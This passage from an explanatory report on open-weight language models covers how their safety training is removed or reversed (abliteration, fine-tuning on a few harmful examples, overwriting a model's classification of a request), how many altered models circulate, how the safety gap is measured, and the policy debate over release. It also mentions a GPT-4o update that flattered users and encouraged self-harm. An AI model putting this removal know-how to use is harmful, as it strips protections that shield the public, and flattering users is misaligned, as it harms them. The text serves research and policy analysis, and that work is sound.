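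The adjustable filters are off by default and add restrictions to the model's own behaviour. With them off, a customer gets the default model, which still has its safety training. This is safer than a mixture that returns to the base model when the harmlessness weight is 0, but less useful to a game studio if the model itself refuses to write the dialogue.

Si and colleagues put the fixed and adjustable rules into one model, PACT, built on Qwen3-8B. Before answering, PACT compares the request with a fixed list of serious risks, such as child exploitation and biological weapons. If it finds a match, it refuses or offers safe information. Otherwise it applies the customer's rules, which can tell it to comply, redirect the user or refuse. The training data included attempts to permit something on the fixed list, each followed by a refusal.

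In the researchers' own test, PACT followed permissive rules much better than the other models. On requests that the customer's rules allowed and the fixed list did not cover, it scored 0.885 on Zhang and colleagues' measure, compared with 0.541 for the next best model. On the same kind of request in CoSApien, it scored 0.959, slightly below the 0.974 of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model. When the customer's rules allowed something that the fixed list prohibited, 99.4% of PACT's replies were safe in the researchers' own test, but only 83.3% were safe on CoSApien. The lower figure may be based on only about a dozen requests.

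Si and colleagues call the fixed rules non-overridable, but only training enforces them. The team plans to release the model, and anyone with its weights could try to remove its refusals or overwrite its classification of a request before it answers. *ShallowDefend*'s model changed its replies when researchers overwrote its decision in a similar way. Si and colleagues list manipulated classifications as an open problem and recommend using the permissive setting only under institutional oversight.

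| Design | What enforces the limit | What changes if users hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted control with a minimum, as at Google | Software on the provider's machines | Users can run the model without that software |
| Reviewed configurations, as in Zhang and colleagues | The provider's review and control of the system prompt | Users write their own configurations |
| Fixed prohibitions within the model, as in Si and colleagues | Training | The prohibitions last until someone edits or bypasses them |
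| Released components for each objective | Nothing | Users can omit, reweight or reverse each component |

A provider can combine the first three designs by reviewing each configuration, training the model to keep certain prohibitions and checking the replies with separate software. Each layer would then catch some of the others' failures. These protections can fail if the provider offers other ways to change the model. For example, Zhang and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it without access to its weights.

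### If users can alter open models anyway

People can already remove refusals from many open-weight models for a few dollars of computing. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose unaligned models, while defenders have to use aligned ones because of their organisations' rules. Adding a harmlessness weight to an open release may therefore add very little to what a determined attacker can already do.

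This reply is strongest for a control that only weakens refusals. A released harmlessness component might also help an attacker reverse alignment, which abliteration does not do. It could also help people who can change a setting but don't know how to edit a model. The reply doesn't apply to the strongest closed models, because customers can't edit weights that the provider keeps. On those models, a badly limited control would create a new risk.

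Legitimate users can edit open models too, but they have more to gain from a good control over harmlessness. A game studio that wants to allow violence but not hatred needs a model that follows that distinction, and the models with their safety removed followed written rules badly. An attacker who wants every request answered doesn't need that precision.

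## Modified open-weight models in circulation and the dispute over release

People who want a model without refusals rarely need to edit one, because others publish finished versions. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 models labelled as abliterated, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Abliterated models there also outnumbered models stripped of their safeguards in other ways. This is partly because the work no longer takes an expert, as automated tools can finish it in minutes on a cheap laptop.

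### What the repositories hold

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for modified models using 18 keywords and found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold the files of one model) from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. Together these had at least 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a good consumer graphics card.

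The earlier search, which found 8,608 repositories, also included words such as "uncensored", "unlock" and "roleplay", so the lower 2026 figure of 6,000 abliterated models does not mean that the supply shrank.

The study then gave harmful requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The selection favoured the largest and most recent model in each family, so these averages don't describe the typical download. Vague answers also counted as compliance. A small unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 41% of the requests.

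This is evidence that safety alignment was removed rather than reversed, although the paper calls it a "complete safety inversion". None of the comparisons shows that a modified model was more harmful than its base model.

### What the counts leave out

Repository counts overstate the variety of altered models because people repackage the same edit for different hardware. A single account hosted 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories, and nearly half of those whose format the study could classify held compressed versions. The keyword "roleplay" probably also brought in models that people had adapted for fiction without removing any safeguards.

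Many of the repositories have hardly any users. The 20 busiest accounts hosted 54% of the repositories and received 85.8% of the downloads, leaving about 14% for the other 1,283 accounts. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since someone who rents a new cloud machine each week may download the same model each time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

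Other omissions make the counts too low. A keyword search misses modified models with unremarkable names, and no public count includes edits that people keep private or alterations that exist only while a model runs. Someone who mixes a base and an aligned model with a negative weight, or adds a steering vector, downloads only the developers' original files and so is indistinguishable from other users in the download statistics.

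The counts measure the supply of ready-made edits. Little is known about how many people use altered models, or for what, because the models run on users' own machines and need no internet connection. NPR had only anecdotes about their use. Several X users said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The head of an AI security company mentioned cybersecurity research as a legitimate use, and a terrorism researcher suggested that police might use them to simulate possible attacks.

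### The safety gap

The risk from an altered model depends on what it knows. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the safety gap, which they define as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Effective dangerous capability is the ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, so it requires both knowledge and willingness to answer.

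A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. The researchers know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore measure knowledge and willingness separately and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of harmless questions on related topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. Compliance is the share of open-ended harmful requests that the model answers, as scored by Souly and colleagues' evaluator.

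The study covered five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning, in one version on only 51 harmful examples, and by erasing the refusal direction. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. The Llama models' accuracy on biology tests rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it.

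Suppose every model complied with 5% of requests before removal and 95% afterwards. The gap would then be 0.9 times the accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The gap widens with scale because larger models answer more accurately, while refusals keep the score before removal low at every size. Testing only the released versions would have hidden this growth, because almost all of them scored below 0.05.

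The measure overstates how much small models know. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed every time would score 25% and still show a gap of more than 0.2. If scores were rescaled so that guessing counted as zero, the accuracies of 55% and 85% would become 40% and 80%, and the gaps would become 0.36 and 0.72. The trend with scale would then be stronger, with the largest model's gap twice the smallest's instead of about one and a half times.

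Other weaknesses could make the estimates too high. A model that picks the right answer to a harmless question may still fail to write a usable reply to a dangerous one. In most cases, fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that the multiplication does not include. Erasing the refusal direction left accuracy about the same. The researchers only fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter model, in a compressed version, because they could not apply the other method to it. The results cover two model families from 2024, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

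A wide safety gap also doesn't show how much danger a release adds. The gap compares a model before and after its safeguards are removed, but an attacker can also use a search engine, a textbook or an altered model already in circulation. Given those alternatives, the releases that add the most danger are those that bring the best open-weight model closer to the best closed one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

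Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

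A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The measure also compares only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag vary with the test. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

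The delay gives companies some time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before open models can exploit them. But a fix protects only the people who have installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a current open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

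### The arguments over release

Zhou and colleagues concluded from their work on emulated disalignment that developers should reconsider open access to language models, even safety-trained ones. Publishing only the aligned model would make their attack harder but would not stop anyone from erasing the model's refusal direction. Withholding capable models altogether would stop both attacks, but justifying it would require evidence of real-world harm, which their experiments were not designed to provide.

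Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made it slightly easier to strip a model's safeguards, but held that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove the safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that did so by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Erasing a direction from a model of that size, the method Arditi and colleagues used, cost under $5.

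The argument holds for determined attackers, to whom a saving of $195 makes little difference, but it is less convincing for everyone else. The tenfold growth in abliterated models suggests that convenience matters, although some of the new models may have replaced ones that people would otherwise have fine-tuned. Nobody has measured whether the growth led to more harm.

The first argument for open release is that it enables safety research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Much of what researchers know about refusal, including how to defend it, comes from experiments that need access to the weights. A ban on open release would hamper this research as well as the attacks.

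Another argument for releasing weights is competition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, also describes uses for which a model hosted by a provider would work badly, such as diagnosing disease in cassava plants on a phone with no signal.

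Some people go further and defend models without safeguards. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would make their position permanent. The case for open weights does not depend on this claim, since a farmer's diagnostic tool and most academic research work well with a model that refuses to help with weapons. But no developer can currently publish weights that permit these uses and reliably prevent use for weapons.

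The strongest argument against release is that it can't be undone. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It can't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which *Open Technical Problems* says had more than three million downloads a month. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is unclear.

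Delaying a release has less effect if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. With a Chinese open model in the lead, a delay by an American developer would do little to limit what attackers can download. A delay would matter more for a model that clearly surpassed every open one.

### Tests, hosts and provenance

Several proposals fall between unrestricted release and no release, and would add checks at different points. Under one, developers would try to strip the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. Most developers of leading open-weight models do not yet do this.

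Regulators would learn little from testing only whether a model's refusals can be removed, since almost every current model would fail. Measuring what the model can do afterwards, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, would be more useful. The test also needs a realistic attack. Young's limited attempts left far more refusals in place than edits that other people had published, so a developer who tries one method a few times could report a reassuring result that others soon disprove. Someone also has to decide in advance what level of remaining capability would stop a release, because none of these measurements can determine that.

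Developers could also release a model in stages, first offering it through an API, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights only if the results were acceptable. They could still withdraw the model during the API stage. That stage would reveal less about the removal of safety alignment, because API customers can't edit the weights.

Other proposals concern the companies between the developer and the user, such as hosting sites, which can restrict models made for harmful purposes. These restrictions could have some effect because most downloads in the 2025 sample were of models from just 20 accounts. However, people who had already downloaded the models would still have their copies, and the removal tool's developer is preparing to keep the tool available if hosts take down abliterated models. Hosts would also have to distinguish models for legitimate security work from the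 rest, often with only a name and a short description to judge by.

Inference providers, which run open-weight models for paying customers, could be required to check who is using altered models at scale. These checks would best cover the most capable models, which are too large for ordinary computers. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. The checks would miss the 8-billion-parameter models that dominate the repositories, because their users don't need a provider.

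Provenance research tries to determine which model an altered version came from and where it has spread. *Open Technical Problems* treats this as a way to study how models are actually used and with what effects. It would also help with the duplicates and missing labels that distort current counts of altered models, and it might help investigators connect a harmful service to a particular release. It can't trace a change that exists only in the memory of a user's machine, so it would miss reversal by logit arithmetic.

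### Law in the United States and the European Union

In Washington, the debate about open weights has mostly been about China. After the first Kimi K3 launch in July 2026, officials reportedly revived a plan to ban Chinese models. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) points out that a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. Officials also considered weaker measures, including limits on government purchasing and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

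Other proposals would promote American alternatives. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would encourage the use of US open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, calls for a legal safe harbour for open weights in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

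None of this addresses the removal of safeguards. About half of the repositories in the 2025 study (4,386 of 8,608) were versions of Meta's Llama models, so excluding Chinese models would have left much of the supply untouched. Releasing more American open-weight models would also give people more models to alter.

The bills on advanced AI are more relevant to the problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress on 4 December, none of which had become law.

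| Bill | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models before deployment, and models must meet federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |

All three would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues do not mention any special treatment of open weights, but the timing of a block matters more for open models than for closed ones. The government can keep the weights private if it acts before release. If it acts a month later, it can stop the developer from distributing them but can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

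The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This probably would not cover an abliterated model that gives a criminal the help he asked for, because the model would be doing what its user intended. The bills also do not seem aimed at the people who make such edits. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, concentrated on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most accounts that publish altered models appear to belong to individuals or small teams.

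The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and basic information about the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of those models must carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

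These duties fall on the original developer and seldom on the person who alters the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Erasing a refusal direction uses a tiny fraction of that.
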